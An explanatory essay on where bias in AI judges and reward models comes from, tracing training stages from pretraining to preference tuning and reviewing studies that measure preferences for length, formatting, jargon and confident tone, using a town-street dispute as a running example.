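# Sources of bias in how AI models judge between arguments

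## How a model comes to judge between arguments

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Developers, researchers and ordinary users now ask such models to say which of two pieces of writing is better. Sometimes the pieces are arguments, that is, texts that give reasons for a conclusion. Suppose a town council has to decide about its shopping street, and someone gives a model these two:

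> The town should close Market Street to cars. Most of its trade comes from people on foot, who stay longer where there is no traffic.

> The town should keep Market Street open to cars. Many of its customers come from villages without a bus, and if they cannot drive in they will shop elsewhere.

When a model judges which argument is better, its answer should ideally depend on merit, meaning how well the reasons support the conclusion. It may also depend on rhetorical features, which are properties of presentation that a writer can change while the reasons stay the same, such as length, lists, jargon and a confident tone. It is hard to discuss where this dependence might come from without knowing how a program that predicts text comes to give verdicts.

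### Three kinds of judge

A model that people use in this way is a judge, a term that covers three different arrangements. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) formally defines two of them. A reward model takes a request and a single answer and returns a number. It scores each of the two Market Street arguments separately, and the one with the higher score wins. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model instructed to compare two texts. It takes the request and both texts and picks one, so the order of the texts can affect its verdict, which cannot happen with a reward model.

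In the third arrangement, a user asks an assistant for its opinion. The assistant works like a prompted judge, but without a rubric. Its prompt contains the user's own wording, perhaps a long conversation, and often a hint of which side the user favors. It replies in prose and may decline to choose. A result about reward models therefore may not hold for an assistant giving advice, even when both were trained from the same model.

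### Pretraining and instruction tuning

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that is a convenient modern example because all its data and intermediate versions are public. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

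Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with a question about the capital of Germany. After the Market Street pair, it might produce a verdict, a third argument, or the rest of an imagined exam paper. Any verdict would reflect what tends to follow such passages in the corpus.

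Instruction tuning trains the pretrained model further on example requests and answers to make it behave as an assistant. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts, with example answers written by members of a team of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The same stage for Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2.15 million prompts, and other models, including GPT-4.1, wrote many of the answers. Pretraining and instruction tuning are also less separate than they were. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some instruction data and worked reasoning into the last parts of base-model training, so even their "base" model has been trained on text in the style of an assistant.

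### Preference data and the reward model

Instruction tuning shows the model one answer to imitate. Preference data adds pairs of answers to the same request, with a label saying which one a person or a model preferred. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. They asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

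Those people were comparing answers to requests, nearly half of which were for a piece of writing. Most of the rest were open questions, brainstorming, chat, rewriting and summarising. The published breakdown has no category for weighing one argument against another. A judge trained on such data has to apply to arguments whatever it learned from answers in general, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that what it learned will suit them.

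A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give any answer a score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from an instruction-tuned model by removing the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, and training the network to output a single number instead. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

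Suppose the reward model gives the argument for closing Market Street a score of 2.4 and the argument for keeping it open 1.4. The gap is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that a labeller would pick the first argument is 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would also give 73%, and a score by itself has no fixed meaning.

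Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other). With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the label agrees with the scores and 1.31 if it disagrees. Compared with giving both answers the same score, a wrong prediction with this gap raises the loss a good deal more than a correct one lowers it. If labellers pick A over B in 73% of many comparisons, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 1 higher than B.

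The score thus estimates how often people choose a text, and the text's merit matters only insofar as it affects their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the task as inferring a hidden reward from preferences that are noisy and may differ from person to person. A 73% share could come from a firmly split population or from people who all lean slightly toward the same text but sometimes choose the other, and the Bradley–Terry formula assigns both cases the same score gap.

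### Reinforcement learning against the scores

The reward model can now replace the labellers in reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer to a request, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without new human labels. The version in Olmo 3 samples eight answers to each prompt and subtracts their mean score from each answer's score, so that training makes answers above the mean more likely and those below it less likely.

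A reward model is accurate only on text somewhat like its training data, and enough optimisation will lead the language model to produce text unlike that data. Developers have therefore usually subtracted from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting model, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty and weighted by β. Ettinger and colleagues, however, dropped it for Olmo 3, on the grounds that removing it allows freer updates and did not destabilise training.

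With the penalty in place, the objective has an exact solution, which real training only approximates. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as follows: the tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(score / β)

Reinforcement learning makes some of the outputs a model could already produce more likely and others less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports from experience that training cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

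The formula also shows how strongly the model's output depends on β. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, then with β = 1 the better-scoring answer ends up e times as likely as the other. That is about 2.7 to 1, which matches the labellers' 73% preference for it. With β = 0.1, the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so a preference shared by about three in four labellers becomes near certainty in the model's output, even though the scores were fitted correctly.

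### Preference tuning without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning of this sort needs several models in memory at once and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it by reading the solution above backwards. Rearranged, it gives the score in terms of probabilities:

score = β × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the request

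The last term is hard to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same request, so the term cancels. The remaining terms predict the labeller's choice from the probabilities that two language models assign to the two answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits this prediction directly to preference data. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and the step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

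DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but it produces an implicit one. Anyone who has both the tuned model and its starting point can score each of the two Market Street arguments by taking the log ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any pair of language models by treating one as if it were a tuned version of the other. The implicit score may differ from the verdict the tuned model writes when asked for its opinion.

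Preference tuning trains a model to produce what preference data favours, either through a separate reward model or directly. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained directly on about 260,000 preference pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of these pairs use a large model's answer as the preferred one and a much smaller model's as the rejected one, a rule of thumb that involves no comparison of the texts. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged four answers to each prompt, and the developers kept the ones it rated best and worst. The remaining 10,000 are conversations of several turns.

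### Checkable answers, and why arguments rarely have them

Some tasks don't require estimating a preference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a method for tasks requiring factual correctness, such as mathematics or writing code. In Olmo 3, a small program compares a mathematical answer with the reference answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Other programs run test cases on code or check that a reply obeys explicit constraints. *What Broke & Why* reports that work on reasoning and agents that uses such rewards often omits preference tuning altogether.

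A few years of sales figures might bear on the factual part of the Market Street dispute, but the council also has to weigh the interests of villagers against those of pedestrians, and no reference answer settles that. Even if the right conclusion were known, it wouldn't show which arguments were good, because a writer can reach a true conclusion for bad reasons or a false one for reasons that looked good at the time. Some arguments can be checked directly, chiefly formal ones such as a proof that a program can verify line by line, but most of what people argue about can't be checked this way.

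When a checker can't score an answer, developers use a judge. About 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 Instruct are general chat, drawn partly from a collection of real conversations that includes political debates. For open-ended chat, a prompted judge, by default Qwen3 32B, scores the answer's quality from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. Ettinger and colleagues print the judge prompt for chats that do have a reference answer. Its criteria include helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and level of detail, but not whether the reasons support the conclusion, though "accuracy" might cover some of that.

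### What depends on the verdicts

Besides supplying training rewards, these verdicts are used to rank models. AlpacaEval, a widely quoted test of chat ability, has a model compare answers, and Ettinger and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They acknowledge that a smaller laboratory benefits from the attention a high score brings, even if its members do not much like the style of the answers that get one. Advice is the use that reaches most people. Ettinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that everyday use of language models centres on general tasks such as seeking advice and looking up information, and someone who asks an assistant which side of a local dispute has the better case may act on the reply.

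If such verdicts lean on presentation in a way that merit does not justify, the lean could have entered at several points:

- Pretraining could leave a model with habits of association that survive into any judge built on it, since a reward model starts life as a language model.
- The tastes of human raters could enter when people label the preference data.
- Labels written by other models could bring those models' preferences into the same data.
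- The fitting of a reward model could turn a weak pattern in the labels into a strong one in the scores.
- Reinforcement learning could strengthen a lean when the reward depends on a model's own verdicts.

In practice, developers repeat the stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production systems keep updating their preference data and reward models, and Lambert describes recent recipes that train several specialised models and then merge their skills into one. A model's output at one stage can become another model's training data at the next, so we can't tell where a bias began from the final verdict alone.

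## When a preference for style or length is a bias

Asking where a bias began assumes that there is one. Long arguments often contain more reasons than short ones, so a judge that tends to pick the longer text may be doing its job. A judge has a bias toward a rhetorical feature when its verdict changes with that feature although the support that the reasons give the conclusion does not. Compare the argument for closing Market Street with this version of it:

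> When everything is taken into account, the town should close Market Street to cars. It is worth bearing in mind that most of its trade comes from people on foot, who, it should be noted, stay longer where there is no traffic.

This version is 17 words longer than the original and gives the same reasons. If a judge prefers the case for keeping the street open to the original, but prefers this version to that case, the added words changed which side won.

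Some studies define bias more broadly. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) includes any influence from factors unrelated to an answer's true quality. Its example is a judge that prefers a long, vague troubleshooting guide to the one short command that would fix a network fault. An answer's quality can include being pleasant to read or easy to scan, but an argument's merit doesn't, so a preference for style or length that is defensible when judging answers may be a bias when judging arguments.

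### Error, disagreement and belief

A judge can make many mistakes without leaning in any direction. Suppose a careful reader has decided which argument is better in each of 100 pairs, and the better one is longer in 50 pairs and shorter in the other 50. Judge X gets 40 right in each half. Judge Y gets all 50 right where the better argument is longer, but only 30 where it is shorter. Both are right 80% of the time, but X picks the longer text 50 times and Y picks it 70 times, so only Y leans toward length. If X's mistakes are due to chance, asking it several times and taking the majority verdict will remove many of them, whereas Y will mostly repeat its mistakes when asked again.

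*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses signal detection theory to make this separation for models that judge answers to questions about images. The theory gives separate estimates of how well a judge can tell good items from bad ones (its discriminability) and how readily it calls something good (its criterion). A plausible explanation attached to an answer might make the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is error, or readier to accept any answer, which is a lean.

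People can also disagree honestly about an argument's merit. Someone who thinks the villagers' access matters more than the street's trade will choose the argument for keeping the street open, and someone who thinks the opposite will choose the other argument. Neither should change their view because one of the texts gains bullet points.

A judge may also favour whatever conclusion it already believes. This serious fault concerns the conclusion, not the presentation. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026) lists a similar fault, fallacy oversight, in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct.

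The effects of belief and style are easy to confuse because the side a writer takes can affect how the text reads. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025), a model judge tended to rate arguments that went against the debater's own prior beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. An experimenter who compared arguments for one side with arguments for the other could therefore measure both effects together. The experimenter can separate them by comparing two versions of an argument for the same conclusion, or by giving the style or length being tested to each side in turn.

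### Three standards

The definition is usable only if someone can establish that merit stayed the same. Researchers have used three standards to establish this: invariance, known truth and agreement with people.

Under invariance, a judge should show no systematic preference between two texts with equal content. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 200 pairs of answers for which an unbiased judge should say "tie". Some pair an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long, and others pair a formatted answer with plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the text with the feature being tested, such as length or formatting, minus the share in which it picks the other text. If a judge picks the formatted text in 40 of 50 pairs, picks the plain text in 5 and calls the other 5 ties, its score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

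This standard requires someone to confirm that the two answers are equal, and it is hard to make an answer nearly three times as long without adding anything to it. A judge that picks at random or calls every pair a tie also meets the standard, but is useless. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer is a cut-off version of the longer one, and the five models tested picked the complete answer in 88 to 100% of cases. Formatting might also help readers, so two people looked at 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, well below the rate for four of the five models. This check is sensible, but it compares the models with people's preferences instead of testing for invariance.

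Where experimenters know the right conclusion, they can see whether a style helps the wrong side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used four detective stories. In each debate one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then regenerated one side's argument and rebuttal in a chosen style and left the other side's turns alone. The style went sometimes to the accuser of the culprit and sometimes to the accuser of the innocent, and 369 people each judged one debate. The researchers fitted

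log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX

where X is +1 if side A has the style, −1 if side B has it and 0 if neither does. The constant α absorbs whatever favoured side A anyway, such as better evidence or speaking first, and β measures the pull of the style. Verdicts moved toward the styled side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In a debate that would otherwise split people evenly, that means about 59% for the side with the style.

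Counting correct verdicts could have missed the effect of style, because a style that helps the true side in half of the debates and the false side in the other half may hardly change the count.

Knowing that style caused a change in judgment also doesn't establish which argument had more merit, and some of the four styles changed the merit itself. The jargon condition changed the wording, and the anchoring condition changed where earlier information reappeared. The "verbosity" condition added a supporting reason, and responding to an added reason is not a bias in the sense used here. The fallacy condition added bad reasoning, and being persuaded by that is worse than preferring a style. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, so only the pooled figure is left, and it mixes all four. Liu and colleagues had also kept a styled debate only if it moved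 at least one of six model judges toward the styled side and none away from it, so the 8.6-point estimate applies to debates selected because their styling had swayed models.

Testing judges on simple facts avoids some of these problems. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), for example, pairs a plain statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with the claim that 0.11 is "undoubtedly" greater. A model that can compare decimals but still picks the wrong statement was presumably swayed by the confident tone. But these statements include no reasons, and most disputes that people bring to a judge have no known correct answer to check against.

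If the standard is agreement with people, a judge only has to respond to a feature about as much as people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues explicitly use this standard. In their view, if people choose the version with a list 80% of the time, an ideal judge does too, and a judge that chooses it 50% of the time is off by 30 points. The standard works for any topic, and nobody has to certify that the versions have equal content. It also suits reward models, which are meant to predict what people choose.

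This standard's weakness is that people may be wrong in the same way as models. The participants who followed the style in the detective debates were people, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models. Human preferences also differ. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogues, human judges leaned toward longer responses by 12.9% and models by 17.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, who read written answers to chat questions, chose the longer version only about a third of the time. The difference may come from the task, the raters or how the longer texts were produced, and the standard can't show which group was responding to merit.

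For arguments, then, agreement with people is evidence about merit but doesn't define it. This evidence is strongest when the people know the subject, have time to think, and are unlikely to share the bias being tested.

### Hard cases

Length is the hardest feature to isolate because extra words usually add content. Suppose the longer argument for closing Market Street had added that the town closed the street to cars for one week in June, and that the bakery and the bookshop each took more money that week than in any other. This is weak evidence, but it gives a judge a reason to prefer the longer text. *BiasScope* (2026), which looks for biases automatically, lists a "completeness bias" toward more comprehensive or detailed answers. In an argument, such a preference is a fault only when the added detail doesn't change how well the conclusion is supported, so the label alone is little help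 in deciding whether a judge is at fault.

Even an example written to illustrate verbosity can add information as well as length. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a sentence about the benefits of exercise, and their longer version adds jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. Someone who wanted advice might reasonably prefer the longer version.

A preference for confident wording is harder to classify as a bias, because hedges change what a reason claims. "Most of its trade probably comes from people on foot" is a weaker premise than the same sentence without "probably". If the only evidence is a count from one Saturday, the hedge is accurate, and dropping it overstates what the writer knows. But a judge that is given only the two texts, and takes each premise at face value, could fairly rate the confident version as giving better support for its conclusion. The pair tests for bias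 only if the judge has information about how strong the evidence is. A cleaner test would include the Saturday count in both versions and change only the writer's tone.

A citation can itself support an argument. Suppose an argument to a council cites a county survey which found that most customers arrive on foot. If the survey exists and did find this, the council has evidence it can check, but the same words give no support if the writer invented the survey. A judge without access to the survey must guess, and trusting a named source is often a good guess. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attaches labels such as "expert" or "unknown" to answers and swaps them to see whether verdicts follow the label. Because the experimenters assign the labels, the labels contain no information about quality, but the judge can't know that. A shift in verdicts therefore shows that the judge relies on the label.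 Calling this reliance a bias also assumes that the judge should have relied on the text, which is most plausible when a reader can assess the reasons without taking anyone's word for them.

Technical vocabulary can also either make an argument more precise or just make it harder to read. The "trade" of a street could mean the number of customers or the money they spend, and the council needs to know which the writer means. Replacing "trade" with "turnover" makes the premise more exact, but replacing "people on foot" with "non-motorised retail visitors" does not. The exercise example for jargon in Bharadwaj and colleagues turns healthy body weight into a phrase about the breakdown of fat in fat cells. This mostly makes the argument harder to understand, but it also adds a claim about mechanism.

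A preference for emotional arguments is not necessarily a bias either. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness* (2025) treats emotional appeal as a persuasion strategy, not as a bias or fallacy in itself. For example, a description of a villager who can no longer reach the pharmacy because a street is closed may move a reader, but it also identifies a harm of the closure.

A practical test for most of these cases is whether removing the feature should make a careful reader, who knows what the writer knows, think the conclusion is less well supported. If so, the feature was part of the argument.

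### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to find out what a judge is responding to when it prefers longer answers. They divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that the request did not already determine. It grows with the number of words. The formula combining the two is only a rough description, since a probability and an entropy have no common unit.

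To test the division, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 requests of AlpacaEval under various instructions. GPT-4 also judged each answer against one written without special instructions, so a 50% win rate means no preference. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and these answers won less than half of their comparisons. A judge that rewarded only length would have preferred them. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details did much worse than the ordinary ones, though their information mass was similar.

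When GPT-4 was the judge, answers prompted for detail won 65.8% of comparisons and answers prompted for brevity won 16.0%. With human judges the figures were 61.6% and 10.8%, so people also preferred detail and were slightly harder on the concise answers than GPT-4 was. Hu and colleagues then compared each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word band of length. The detailed answers now won 55.4% and the concise ones 28.4%, and the human figures shifted similarly, to 56.0% and 29.6%. Much of the original difference came from comparing answers of unequal length.

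They conclude that length affects the verdict mainly through information. This is good evidence against the crudest account, in which the judge in effect counts words, but it doesn't rule out bias, because information may not support the conclusion. For example, adding to the Market Street argument that the street has 41 shops, is 320 metres long and takes its name from a cattle market would increase the information mass without helping to decide whether to let cars in. A judge that favours arguments containing such relevant-looking facts would be biased even if it passed the pasting test.

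Hu and colleagues also found that ten reward models all scored concise answers lowest (1.2 on average) and detailed answers highest (4.1), with ordinary answers in between (3.2). The paper calls this a length bias, but by its own distinction the models could equally be responding to the information in the answers. The texts were all answers to general requests, and in the main experiments one model both wrote and judged them, so the proportions may not carry over to arguments.

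### Making two texts that differ in one feature

To isolate a feature's effect, researchers use a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one text that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing the average scores of different texts with and without the feature can mislead. If the negative film reviews in a collection also contain more spelling mistakes, the comparison will mix the effect of negativity with the effect of bad spelling. It can then show a large effect of negativity on a reward model whose scores don't depend on it.

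What they want to estimate is the average treatment effect:

effect = average of (score of the text with the feature − score of the same text without it)

No existing dataset contains both versions of each text, so a language model has to write the missing one. It might be told to make the text longer and change nothing else, but it changes other things too. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, corrected spelling mistakes almost every time, whatever change they had asked for. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of the feature being tested, such as length, and these general corrections.

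Their solution, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original state, and to leave the original out of the comparison. For the short Market Street argument, the steps would be:

1. Ask the rewriter to make the argument longer and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to make that longer version shorter again and change nothing else.
3. Compare the judge's scores for the two rewritten texts.

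RATE compares two rewritten versions of a text, so the rewriter's other changes should cancel out. One example tests whether beginning with a vowel affects a film review's score, which it should not. A badly misspelled review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. The rewriter made it begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When the rewriter restored "It" and left the spelling correct, the score was still −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE correctly estimates no effect. As the researchers misspelled more of the words in such reviews, the simpler methods' estimates moved further from zero, but RATE's stayed close to it.

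On several leading reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than comparing averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. However, their proof that RATE is accurate assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that the effect of those changes on the score adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption probably holds for spelling corrections, but it looks doubtful for length, because a model asked to write more may well add new details and a model asked to write less may drop some. Those changes don't cancel, and they matter most for merit, so someone still has to read the pairs and check the reasons.

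The instructions also need checking. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE for all five features they studied, but in their appendix, the second instruction for list formatting is to remove flattery. This may be only a copying error, but a pair made with that instruction would not reliably differ in formatting.

A prompted judge sees both texts at once, so it should see every pair in both orders. A verdict that changes with the order is a presentation flip and is not evidence about the feature. Soumik tested a rule that keeps a verdict only if it is the same in both orders and otherwise records a tie. Experimenters must also record whether the winning text had the feature, not just its position. In Soumik's expanded pairs, the longer answer came first in 34 of 50 cases, so a judge that always chose the first text would have seemed to prefer longer answers. When studying a feature other than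 length, it helps to limit the difference in length between the texts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* drops pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the preferred one.

### Skew and miscalibration

Given a set of counterfactual pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues calculate two rates. Skew is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the judge's pick differs from that of the human majority. For N pairs:

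skew = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Here mᵢ is 1 if the judge picks the version with more of the feature in pair i and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is defined the same way for the majority of the human raters. The human skew is the average of the hᵢ.

A judge can match the human skew exactly and still disagree with people every time. Take 100 pairs in which one version is longer, and suppose people pick the longer text in pairs 1–50 and the shorter one in the rest. Three judges might compare with them as follows:

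| | Picks the longer text in | Skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | pairs 1–50 | 50% | – |
| Judge A | pairs 1–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Judge B | pairs 51–100 | 50% | 100% |
| Judge C | all pairs | 100% | 50% |

Judge B chooses the longer text no more often than people do overall, but it chooses the longer text in exactly the pairs where people choose the shorter one. People may be noticing which of the longer texts add a reason. Judge C has the strongest preference for length of the three judges, yet it agrees with people on half of the pairs, while Judge B agrees with them on none.

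Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the judge and people choose differently, can never be smaller than the gap between their skews, and it is often much larger. On the jargon pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models picked the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time and people picked it 20.9% of the time. If the models' picks were unrelated to people's, the two would differ on about 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). The measured miscalibration was above 50%, so the models matched people's choices no better than unrelated picks would, which the 27-point gap in skew does not show.

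Some miscalibration comes from the human raters. Three raters judged each pair, and the published agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it cannot fall below 67%. Raters who each chose one of the two texts at random would average 75%. The rate was 71.9% for the length pairs and 85.7% for vagueness, where the researchers were the raters. Raters could also answer "tie", which lowers the rate, so those who judged the length pairs were not necessarily guessing. But most of the majorities on length must have been two to one, and three other people might have reversed many of them. A judge could therefore disagree with these majorities quite often without being biased.

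## Length, formatting, jargon and confidence

### Length

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges preferred longer arguments, because such a preference could distort their main results. They had two language models argue for rival answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. Debaters that revised their arguments after criticism won more often, but their arguments also became much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the revisions themselves or the added length explained the wins.

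They therefore held a tournament over 291 questions. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debated with instructions to use 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess, which turns a difference between two ratings into a chance of winning:

chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating 2 − rating 1) / 400))

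A 100-point lead in the ratings corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a 200-point lead to a 76% chance. Khan and colleagues plot the ratings but don't give the numbers, and they describe a "notable rise" as arguments got longer. They conclude that the judge preferred longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones.

The tournament alone doesn't establish that much, because the longer arguments may have won partly by containing more evidence. A debater with 300 words has room for more quotations, and a judge that can't read the story depends on them. In a separate test, GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when debaters used only quotations and least accurately when they used none. Every debater argued for the right answer in some debates and the wrong one in others. Comparing these debates could help separate the two effects, because extra evidence should mostly help the right side, whereas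 a preference for length should help both sides equally. The published ratings for length combine the two sides, so they don't allow this comparison. For the main experiment, the researchers asked for 100 words and discarded any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

More recent judges differ in their length bias. Soumik tested five of them on 50 pairs of answers to questions about mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. A positive bias score below means that the judge picked the longer answer more often than the shorter one.

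| Judge | Short prompt | Reasoning before the verdict | Reasoning, a rubric and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

If Llama never called a tie, its first score means it picked the longer answer in 72% of pairs. But with only 50 pairs, a score near zero has a margin of error of up to 0.28 either way. The first column is therefore not firm evidence that GPT-4o or Claude prefers either length, and even Gemini Flash's +0.24 could be chance. In 16 of the pairs, the rewriting model shortened the answer it was supposed to expand, so the longer text was the original rather than a padded version.

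Telling the judges to reason before deciding did not help. Eight of the ten scores in the last two columns are higher than the same judge's score with the short prompt, and GPT-4o went from no clear preference to a moderate one. Soumik suggests elaborate prompts may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. The rubric would encourage this, since two of its five criteria are completeness and depth of reasoning.

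*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* describes a larger test called JudgeBiasBench, which covers 18 judges and also uses answers to general requests. The researchers began with pairs in which people had preferred one answer. A model then rewrote both answers, weakening a feature such as length in the preferred one and adding it to the other. The main result is the share of correct verdicts that the rewriting overturned:

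sensitivity = (verdicts right before rewriting and wrong after it) / (verdicts right before rewriting)

Sensitivity to length was 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 30.5% for o4-mini and 66.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. It ranged from 12.5% to 38.2% across the seven reward models.

These percentages overstate the net effect of a feature because they ignore verdicts that moved the other way. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned 384 right verdicts into wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts into right ones, so its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models, the counts were 288 and 243, a difference that could be due to chance. For GPT-3.5-Turbo they were 1,087 and 118, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo was clearly following the added features, while much of the movement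 in the two stronger judges may have come from close decisions and unintended changes in the rewriting.

A filter in the benchmark probably works in the opposite direction. The researchers kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the answer that people had preferred. This removed pairs in which rewriting had changed which answer was better, but it also removed pairs in which Gemini chose the wrong answer because of its length. In Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the strongest preferences for length and the strongest for formatting. The filter kept only 291 of the 500 length pairs, and it probably removed some of the most misleading pairs.

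### Formatting

A text's layout is easier than its length to change without altering the content. For Soumik's formatting test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers both as plain prose and in markdown, a notation that marks headings, bullet points and bold type with characters such as # and *. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The bias score for markdown over prose was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. If a judge never calls a tie, a score of +0.76 means it picks markdown 88% of the time.

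Soumik calls this a bias because the two people who checked 30 of the pairs did not share the preference. But two people are a very small sample, and one of them was the study's author. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time, and agreed on only 53% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Soumik left out a third volunteer, who had chosen "Response 1" every time.

The two human readers together chose markdown 57% of the time, with a stated margin of 13 points either way, so the upper end is 70%. On the same 30 pairs, Gemini Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini Flash 90% and Claude 83%, and chance within the sample is unlikely to explain the gap for these three judges. Llama's 73% is barely above the upper end, although it chose plain prose only 3% of the time and called the remaining pairs ties. GPT-4o chose markdown 53% of the time, close to the human figure. The margin was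 also calculated as if the 60 human choices were independent, but they came from two people reading the same pairs, so it is a poor guide to how other readers would choose.

The annotators saw rendered headings and bullets, whereas a language model reads the raw # and * characters. They were also choosing the text they would rather read and use, and someone could prefer a neat layout while thinking the plain version answered the question just as well. Their choices are therefore only roughly comparable to a judge's verdicts.

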